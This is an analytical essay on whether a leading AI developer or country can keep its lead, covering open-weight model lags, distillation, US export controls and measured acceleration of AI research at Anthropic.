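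Nuclear deterrence limits sabotage too. A country that bombed American data centres would risk a nuclear response, just as the United States would if it invaded Russia. Hacking is less likely to start a war, but it may only delay a project. Pimpale thinks rivals would have to act early, because a leader that is far enough ahead will already have trained AI that can help it stay there.

Gradual progress makes it harder for rivals to decide when to attack a leading AI project. If AI improved in one dramatic step, they might agree on what to watch for. When each new model is only slightly better than the last, no single model clearly justifies attacking a nuclear power. AI is also hard to monitor because civilian and military projects use much of the same hardware and software. A government might therefore wait too long, or attack a project that was never going to threaten it.

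## How fast rivals catch up with the AI leader

A leader that wants to turn better AI into lasting power has to stay ahead long enough to use it. Since 2024, other leading companies have usually matched the best publicly available model within weeks or months, and open-weight models have followed a few months later. But computing power is spread much less evenly than good models, and a rival with an equally good model but a tenth of the chips can run only about a tenth as many copies.

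### How long leads have lasted

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top place changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median stay there was about seven weeks.

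These numbers understate how secure the leading company is, because companies often overtake their own models. Among the publicly available models that Epoch AI scored, the leader changed three times between December 2025 and June 2026, from GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro and then GPT-5.5 Pro, all made by OpenAI. Still, OpenAI's margin was sometimes tiny. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, a difference far too small for the index to measure reliably.

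The lag between the best AI models and the best open-weight models shows how long it takes before anyone with enough hardware can run something similar to the leading model. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI measured how far back it had to go to find a date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The lag averaged four months, or six if the open-weight model had to score strictly higher than the older model. An earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average of three months.

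The lag seems to be somewhat longer for hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Zhipu (Z.ai). On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. On long attacks against simulated networks, it got about as far as a model almost seven months older. In 2025 AISI found a gap of six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a later estimate for hacking, based on Zhipu's GLM-5.3, and another for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

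*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. A closed model had reached the same score 93 days earlier.

| Ability tested | Date | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI) | January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
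| Hacking (AISI) | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Hacking (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| General ability (Raschka) | December 2026 | 3 months |

The methods differ too much for the table to show a trend, partly because the lag depends on the day you measure it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published it on 4 November, and its lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. If a developer publishes a model every six months and each is two months behind at launch, the lag rises from two months to eight before the next release and averages five. With yearly releases, it would rise to 14 months and average eight.

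### Is the real gap larger?

Epoch AI thinks its method probably understates the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily for the public ones. Leading companies also don't always release their best models, and a model that outsiders can't test doesn't count towards the frontier.

Tests can also make a model look more useful than it is. DeepSeek-R1, for example, is an open-weight model that caused a panic on the American stock market in January 2025, but Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used it for economically valuable work. They think this has changed, and that GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that have earned Anthropic a lot of money. When CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI, evaluated the hacking abilities of GLM-5.2,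 it judged the model probably the best of its kind at release but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

When progress is fast, a rival can be only a few months behind the leader and still be much less capable. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that in late November Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on another Artificial Analysis index, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65.

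Whether a lead of a few months would be decisive depends on how fast progress becomes. By Kokotajlo's conversion, a four-month lead would be decisive only if progress were about 90 times as fast as in the industrial era. His later correction suggests that the lead would shrink as progress sped up to that rate.

### How followers copy the leader

DeepSeek-R1 is an example of several kinds of copying. OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek published R1 about four months later. R1 matched the score of the best closed model from 130 days earlier on Raschka's index, although *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that it didn't fully catch up with o1-preview on a different test. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10²⁴ computing operations, and its very speculative estimate for o1 is ten times higher.

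The simplest way to copy the leader is to learn from what it makes public. Even a demonstration can help, as Davidson noted about o1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after the first had done it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

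Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Some have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral in France, but others join the leaders, which pay more. A junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. These moves therefore may not help the followers more than the leader.

A follower can also train its own model on the answers of a better one, which is usually called distillation. Researchers trained several small models on answers from R1 and tested them on a mathematics competition. R1 itself scored 79.8 per cent, while the copies scored 72.6 per cent with 32 billion parameters, 55.5 per cent with 7 billion and 28.9 per cent with 1.5 billion. Distilling R1 can take as few as 4 billion tokens, or fragments of text. The Chinese company MiniMax may have collected around 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's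 Claude.

According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation. It blamed Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. Moonshot had already denied that distillation explained how good Kimi K3 was, crediting changes to the model's design. Even if Anthropic is right about who sent the messages, their number doesn't measure how much they helped the developers.

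Theft would be faster than any of these, because somebody who copied the leader's trained parameters would immediately have an equally good model. If Chinese companies regularly did this, we might expect their best models to trail the leader's by days instead of months. But a government that stole a model for its spies or its army would have good reason to keep it secret, so we can't rule out that kind of theft from the public record.

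Epoch AI doubts that copying can fully make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power. The leader can use most of the same methods. OpenAI, for example, can read DeepSeek's papers and examine its open-weight models. Distillation helps the follower more, but Epoch AI guesses that it reduces the computing power needed by a factor of several, not ten. Even a company that understood a new model perfectly on the day of its release might need three months to train its own, while the leader kept working. Copying seems to explain why followers stay close, but it wouldn't by itself let them overtake the leader.

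### Who has the chips and the money

The United States leads China by much more in resources than in models. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the United States' AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's, although the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies Zhipu and MiniMax combined, and OpenAI spent even more. American companies are now building data centres that each cost tens of billions of dollars. Epoch AI describes the whole build-out as larger than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme at their peaks.

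China's six leading AI companies also trail in revenue, together earning about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. By August 2026, Anthropic alone was earning at a rate of more than $65 billion a year, according to Cloutier and colleagues.

The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argue that the high fixed cost of training favours a market with few firms. Suppose training a model costs $10 billion and each hour of its work then costs $1 in chips and electricity. A company that sells 10 billion hours spends an average of $2 an hour, while one that sells 1 billion spends $11. The larger company can charge a price that would bankrupt the smaller one, and can spend the profit on a better model.

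But the smaller company can avoid paying for the same training by waiting a few months and copying, and then offer similar ability for much less. AISI found that GLM-5.2 got as far in a long simulated attack as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at a cost of about $46 instead of $85. On short tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro both always solved, Claude cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost 28 cents. These figures are based on advertised prices, which a company may set below cost to win customers. Still, such large differences suggest that a leader can't charge a high price for the same model for long.

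Many customers are happy with a slightly older model. In July 2026 the five models that developers used most on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI, were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). OpenRouter gives a distorted picture of the market, since most Claude users don't go through it, and the revenue figures show that the American leaders still earn far more. The market seems to be splitting between a few companies that can afford to build the best models and many more that compete to sell models as good as the best of half a year ago.

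That is some protection against a single company but less against a single country, because the companies with the most computing power are nearly all American.

### What export controls have achieved

The United States has tried to keep its lead over China in AI. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, recounts that in October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of chipmaking equipment. Four years later, Chinese developers were still only months behind. One reason is that they could rent American chips in other countries, which the original rules did not prevent.

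A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires overseas data centres to have a licence to provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China. Some operators that already provide such services have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), which uses "SI" to mean AI.

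People inside the Chinese companies expect delays. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but one of these people told Reuters that it might not appear until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot usually releases a major model about every six months, and expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. In the example above, a one-year interval would raise a developer's average lag from five months to eight. Tom's Hardware suggests the overall gap could reach nine months. The best Chinese model might not fall that far behind, though, because several companies release models at different times and some depend less on foreign data centres.

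It's also hard to separate the effect of the chip rules from that of stronger safeguards against distillation, which had already delayed GLM-5.5. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the safeguards to matter sooner, because developers use other models' answers mainly to refine a model they have already trained. A shortage of computing power affects the long initial training of a new flagship model, so its effects would appear later.

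Zhipu may have found one way round the shortage of computing power. In late November it released GLM-5.4, which it says performs as well as models three or four times its size. Moonshot is looking for computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, whose chips are still much worse than Nvidia's. Huawei's next AI chip should perform 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin performs 35 to 50 quadrillion. China could partly compensate by using more chips, but it also struggles to make enough of them.

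So far, the export controls seem to have left China short of computing power without making its models fall far behind. Without the controls, its models might already have caught up, though nobody knows. Epoch AI expects the gap to persist or grow over the next two or three years, but it is much less sure about the longer run because China may eventually make its own advanced chips. British laws against exporting machinery eventually failed, but a few years' delay might matter more with AI than it did with cotton.

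It isn't clear how large a lead the United States would consider sufficient. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as they are ahead of authoritarian countries. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how far ahead was far enough, and none had a clear answer. Qian thinks much of the fear of Chinese progress comes from mistaking plans for achievements. If so, an insecure government could keep widening its lead and gain the kind of dominance Davidson describes without deciding to seek it.

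### Keeping the strongest models back

Leading developers now limit who can use their models' strongest cyber capabilities, mainly to keep them from criminals and hostile governments. These limits also make the models harder to copy, because a company can't train on the outputs of a model it can't access. AISI thinks the delay before open-weight models catch up gives defenders useful time, because a developer can't monitor or withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

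We can't tell yet whether restricted access is slowing rivals down. The hacking abilities of closed models jumped in April 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI had estimated that open-weight models lag by four to seven months, but warned that this didn't show whether they would repeat that jump. In October Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind, which is too close to the date of the jump to tell whether it has matched the April models. If the usual lag holds, an open-weight model should match them by about the end of 2026. If none has by the middle of 2027, that would be decent evidence that restricted access slows rivals down, though a shortage of chips could produce the same result.

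Restricting access to a model does less to slow a rival that doesn't need to copy it. GPT-5.5 completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network only a month after Claude Mythos Preview did, and there is no sign that OpenAI needed access to Anthropic's model to do so. Safeguards against distillation also work only if all the leading companies adopt them, because a follower can train on whichever good model is easiest to reach. Restricted access therefore seems more likely to leave a few companies ahead of everyone else than to put one of them ahead of the others.

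If companies sell only their second-best models, the published lag measures how far rivals are behind those models, which can hide how large the lead really is. A government that relied on the published lag could be badly surprised by the leader's actual advantage.

### When no person knows the secrets

Kokotajlo expects copying the leader to get much harder once AI does the research, because spies would have no human staff to recruit or join. In a 2025 exchange with Davidson, he added that stopping the AIs from leaking would be easy, at least compared with stopping a whole industry of people, and that a leader with better AI would become harder to hack.

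Davidson agreed that spying would decline but doubted that it matters much today. He guessed that rivals had learned more from OpenAI selling o1 and publishing about it than from spies. Recent evidence supports him, since American companies complain mostly about distillation, which doesn't require a disloyal employee. Anyone who can buy access to a model can try to distill it, whether people or machines invented the methods behind it. Chinese developers also follow published research, and the leader would still have to decide whether to publish.

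Replacing the staff with AI researchers would therefore close one channel through which rivals catch up, although somebody could still steal the AI researchers, as Aschenbrenner warned. The leader would have to close the other channels deliberately by selling less. Selling only weaker models might be a tolerable compromise, though the company would still lose some revenue.

Kokotajlo also relies on his earlier claim that leaks won't speed up as much as research. When Davidson objected that rivals would have AI to help them copy, Kokotajlo accepted this for rivals with equally good AI, but he was imagining one country months ahead of everyone else.

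So the argument only works if the leader is already well ahead. If several companies automate their research within weeks of one another, each can use its own AI to reconstruct what the others have done. If one company gets there six months earlier, and those six months bring decades of normal progress, the lack of human leaks could help it stay ahead. On the evidence since 2024, it would be unusual for one company to lead all others by six months, but not for one country to do so, provided it kept its companies from sharing their best models abroad.

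### Similar models, unequal computing power

A country with AI models as good as its rival's can still be far behind in what it can do with them. Suppose the United States and China have the same model, but the United States has 16 times as much computing power to run it. The United States could then run 16 million AI workers for every million in China. For ordinary office work, that difference would probably matter far more than having a model that was four months newer. Economic power therefore depends mainly on computing power, at least once AI can do most of the work.

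Hacking is different because one success may be enough. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. An attacker with few chips can afford that, so the quality of its model matters more than how many copies it can run. A defender may have to check millions of programs for flaws, which takes a lot of computing power as well as a good model. Other military uses need some of both, plus factories to build weapons such as missiles, which a new model can't replace.

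A leader who wants to rule his own country without others' cooperation doesn't need the newest model, so an open-weight one might be enough. The data centres to run it everywhere would be harder to get. A head of state may be able to commandeer them, but a private conspirator would have to build or rent them without attracting attention.

Nobody can take back an open-weight model from the people who have downloaded it, but a company can lose rented computing power when a government changes the rules, as may soon happen to Moonshot. Spreading models widely therefore keeps rivals from being left with nothing, but they may still lack the computing power to use those models on a large scale.

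Companies with more chips may also improve their models faster. They can run more experiments, which take up most of AI companies' computing power, and more copies of their best AI to help with research. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought this help was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. Followers could then fall further behind even if their share of the world's chips stayed the same.

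## Whether AI is speeding up research and the wider economy

AI companies use their own models to write code, run experiments and look for better ways to train the next model. A company with better AI can therefore do research faster, which could widen its lead. Electricity had only a weak version of this feedback. Electric machine tools helped make better generators, but engineers still had to design the generators. If AI does more of the work of designing new models, each advance might speed up the next inside a few companies while most of the economy has hardly changed.

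### When the feedback loop sustains itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight colleagues, examines when AI progress would keep accelerating even if companies added no more staff or computing power. They measure the efficiency of training methods by how much computing power it takes to reach a given level of ability, so a method that needs half as much is twice as efficient. More efficient methods lead to more capable AI, which makes further research more productive. But researchers find the easier improvements first, so each doubling of efficiency takes more work than the last.

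The acceleration sustains itself if

return to research × effect of AI on research × effect of methods on AI > 1

The first term is the percentage by which efficiency rises when research effort rises by 1 per cent. The second measures the effect of AI capability on research effort in the same way, and the third measures the effect of efficiency on AI capability. Each round of improvement leads to a proportionally larger one if the product of the three terms is above 1, and to a proportionally smaller one if it is below 1.

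Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, and each later one takes twice as much research effort as the one before. The second doubling then takes 16 months if better AI makes research 1.5 times as productive after every doubling, but eight months if it makes research three times as productive.

| Doubling | Months, if research becomes 1.5 times as productive each time | Months, if research becomes 3 times as productive each time |
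|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 16 | 8 |
| Third | 21 | 5.3 |
| Fourth | 28 | 3.6 |

The doublings speed up only if research becomes more than twice as productive with each one. The right-hand column can't continue forever, because it would fit infinitely many doublings into three years. Real progress wouldn't necessarily slow down as it does in the left-hand column, because companies keep hiring researchers and buying chips.

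The assumption about effort is close to what Cunningham and colleagues estimate. Research effort and efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so each doubling of efficiency has taken about twice the effort of the last. They also estimate that each doubling corresponds to about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the loop to sustain itself, each point would have to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent.

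They put the actual figure at around 9 per cent. After Anthropic's models had gained 16 points, its engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. That works out at research becoming about 1.5 times as productive with each doubling of efficiency, as in the left-hand column. The engineers probably overestimated the benefit, and research depends on more than their labour. But an average over 16 points may not show a recent rise, and Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit per point has been increasing. In a note for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill wrote that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

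How soon researchers benefit from an improvement in AI also matters, and *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) accounts for this delay. A strong feedback loop that takes two years to complete would give rivals plenty of time to respond. The delay may be short at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026.

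### How much faster Anthropic is improving its models

In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research Claude does. Claude "led" 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "led" means AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. AI at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

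To build the index, Anthropic collected about 15,000 research tasks from its records for July. One Claude model investigated how staff did them, and another rated how much AI had contributed. The rating model might share the blind spots of the models it was rating. The index also doesn't show how much time AI saved. If the 26 per cent had taken 26 per cent of researchers' time and AI cut that to zero, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. Any larger gain would have to come from the tasks on which AI helps people.

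The pace of model improvement is a more direct measure. Anthropic had not found a sustained doubling of its earlier pace, according to its system cards, the technical reports it publishes with new models. The card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7 times.

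The most thorough estimate so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed employees and examined results for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The speed-up was 1.9 times on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounted for around 80 per cent of the acceleration, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause.

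METR stressed how uncertain its estimate was, saying the true figure might be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. The earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the estimate falls to 1.4 times if it includes models from all developers. Either Anthropic's older models were better than their scores suggested, or Anthropic adjusts its models less to the tests than other companies do.

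The technology writer Ramez Naam had been more sceptical in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, published in September. He read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. METR had access to unreleased models. thezvi concedes that, from the released models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump and no lasting change of pace. But METR's measure relies on tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it can't show that the models improved equally at the messier parts of research.

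Outsiders also can't check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that revealing what caused the speed-up would be commercially harmful and could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Withholding the evidence may be responsible, but it is also an example of the hoarding that Kokotajlo described.

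A doubled pace doesn't prove that the loop sustains itself. A one-off improvement in AI tools could double the speed of research and then add nothing more, and Anthropic's resources were growing at the same time. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in this. The result was still a surprise. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

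### Why more code doesn't mean equally fast research

Anthropic's staff report far larger gains than the company's results suggest. In informal polls, users of its best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If those answers are accurate, such a quick doubling might be enough for a self-sustaining loop.

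METR regarded these answers as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a small staff survey, partly because people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. The tools are much better now, but people haven't necessarily become better at judging their own speed.

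The amount of code is easier to measure, and Anthropic's engineers were adding about eight times as much per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But if coding takes half of a researcher's time and the other half can't go any faster, even instant coding would only double the pace of research. One commenter discussing an analysis by Kwa, a METR researcher, described using AI to test many more product ideas but finding good ones about as often as before.

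People also have to check the code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this review has become the bottleneck. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* says that by August, agents directed by employees ran for six times as many hours as the employees worked. These agents spent around 80 per cent of their sessions waiting for a person to respond.

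OpenAI's figures have a similar limitation. The chart that Willison (2026) discusses shows spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day for the median researcher in late August. It shows that OpenAI thinks the agents are worth paying for, but not how much faster its research has become.

### What faster research does to a lead

Suppose a leader is four months ahead of its nearest rival, and both progress at the same pace. The leader then doubles its pace, and the rival does the same six months later. In those six months, the leader makes as much progress as it used to make in a year, while the rival makes only six months' worth. The gap grows from four months' worth of progress at the old pace to ten. But the rival now moves twice as fast, so it needs five months to reach the leader's current position, only one month more than before, even though the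 leader has far more ideas that the rival lacks.

If the rival never speeds up, it is 16 months behind after a year, and the gap keeps widening. The feedback loop therefore helps a company most if it can keep others from using similar AI. The leading American developers seem unlikely to keep it from one another for long, since they have usually matched one another's models within months. If improvements leak between companies, the whole industry could even keep accelerating when no company could on its own.

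A follower with far fewer chips is in a worse position, because it can't run as many AI researchers or experiments. Cunningham and colleagues expect that even small differences in technical skill could become large differences in power if progress accelerates. A country with most of the world's computing power might hold such an advantage more securely than any one of its companies could.

### From better models to more output

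AI could become much better at improving AI without becoming equally good at other work. A computer can check whether a training method uses less computing power or a proof is correct much more easily than whether a business plan is sound, so AI can practise the first two tasks millions of times. Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely at first in easily checked tasks, such as software and mathematics. Economic growth might then change little, but the acceleration could still matter for power, because a computer can also easily check whether many kinds of hacking attack have got into their target.

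AI has advanced fastest in programming, but even there much of the gain does not reach customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads. Some of the extra code may improve products without leading to a new release, but the result is consistent with the bottlenecks at Anthropic.

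Use of AI is spreading through the rest of the economy. According to the US Census Bureau's survey, the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. A firm that occasionally asks a chatbot to write an email counts the same as one that has reorganised its work around AI, so the figure doesn't show how much firms have changed.

Large companies are further ahead in adopting AI. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives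 expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4 per cent over the next three years.

These surveys may miss some benefits. If AI lets every firm in an industry work more cheaply, competition can pass the savings on to customers and leave profits unchanged. People also get value from free chatbots, but little of that value appears in GDP. Anthropic's interviews with 58 of its customers provide more detailed evidence. According to Head Topics' summary of the study, firms more often gained by doing more work or providing a better service than by cutting costs. Only two had laid off workers because of automation, though about two-thirds had reduced hiring. These customers are probably more enthusiastic about AI than most firms.

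### Compared with electrification

Electric motors supplied about 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and a little over half in 1919, which was 37 years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by August 2026 more than a fifth of American firms were using AI. If the share kept growing by six percentage points a year, it would reach half in 2031, less than nine years after ChatGPT's release.

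By this measure AI is spreading several times as fast as electricity did, partly because firms already had computers and internet connections. But the factory figures measure how much of the work electricity was doing, whereas the Census figures measure only how many firms use AI at all. Many early factories installed electric motors before they reorganised production, and many firms may now be at a similar stage with AI. The surveys of profits and productivity are the better comparison, and so far their results look much like those from the early decades of electricity.

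This stage might be shorter with AI because AI can help with the reorganisation. A factory owner in 1900 needed engineers to redesign the building, while a manager today can ask an AI agent to write the software that connects two departments. In the study of Anthropic's customers, 80 of 100 internal programs automated work that people had done by hand. But the manager still has to decide what the departments should do, persuade the staff and answer for any mistakes.

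### The United States and China

According to Ding's theory, the country that uses AI most widely should gain more than the one that invents it first. No good statistics compare AI use by American and Chinese firms. In September 2025 Anthropic found that people in richer countries used Claude far more. Singapore used it 4.6 times as much as expected for its working-age population, and India only 0.27 times as much. But Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so we can't learn much about adoption there from its data.

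Surveys of individuals suggest that generative AI use was about as common in China as in the United States in mid-2025. The China Internet Network Information Center counted 515 million users of generative AI, about 36 per cent of the population. The Pew Research Center found that 34 per cent of American adults had used ChatGPT. The definitions differ, and neither figure shows what people used AI for or how often.

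To speed up adoption, China's government set a target in August 2025 for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70 per cent use by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Cheap open-weight models should help, as should China's huge manufacturing industry if AI becomes useful in factories. However, China may miss these targets, and Ding has argued that it is worse at spreading new technologies through its economy than its research record suggests. American firms have access to more computing power and the best closed models, and they can also pay to use Chinese open-weight models. Neither country currently seems to have a large enough lead in everyday use to produce the kind of economic dominance Davidson describes.

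### Can a laboratory run ahead of the economy?

The adoption figures support Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the economy. Capabilities have risen quickly, but most firms report little change in productivity. METR's findings are also compatible with their view that AI has not replaced researchers' creativity. METR was told that research at Anthropic advanced mainly through people working with AI. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. But METR also saw signs that autonomous work would soon contribute more, which would weaken one of the conditions that Narayanan's position depends on.

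An AI laboratory is much easier to reorganise around AI than a hospital. Its staff know the technology, experimental training methods don't need a licence, and a failed experiment usually harms no patients. A developer could therefore gain a lot from AI before most other organisations do. Slow adoption in the wider economy gives the developer's rivals time to catch up only if they use it to automate their own research.

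The laboratory still needs money. In another of Cunningham and colleagues' feedback loops, better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which lead to better AI. This can happen inside one company without any visible effect on GDP. Investors can also fund laboratories before the revenue arrives, and they currently finance much of the leading laboratories' spending. But if customers gained little from AI for many years, investors would probably stop funding them. Slow adoption would then limit the laboratories unless a government paid for the research.

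Physical limits could matter sooner. Some improvements in training methods help only very large models, so a company without more chips may eventually gain little from new ideas. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A company also needs to test its AI on problems from the outside world, and its own staff can't supply all of them.

The figures on profits and adoption are therefore an unreliable warning of concentrated power. They could stay flat for several years while one company or government became much better at research or hacking. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" set in its own safety policy. Rivals and regulators without access to unreleased models could not have known how much faster those models were improving.
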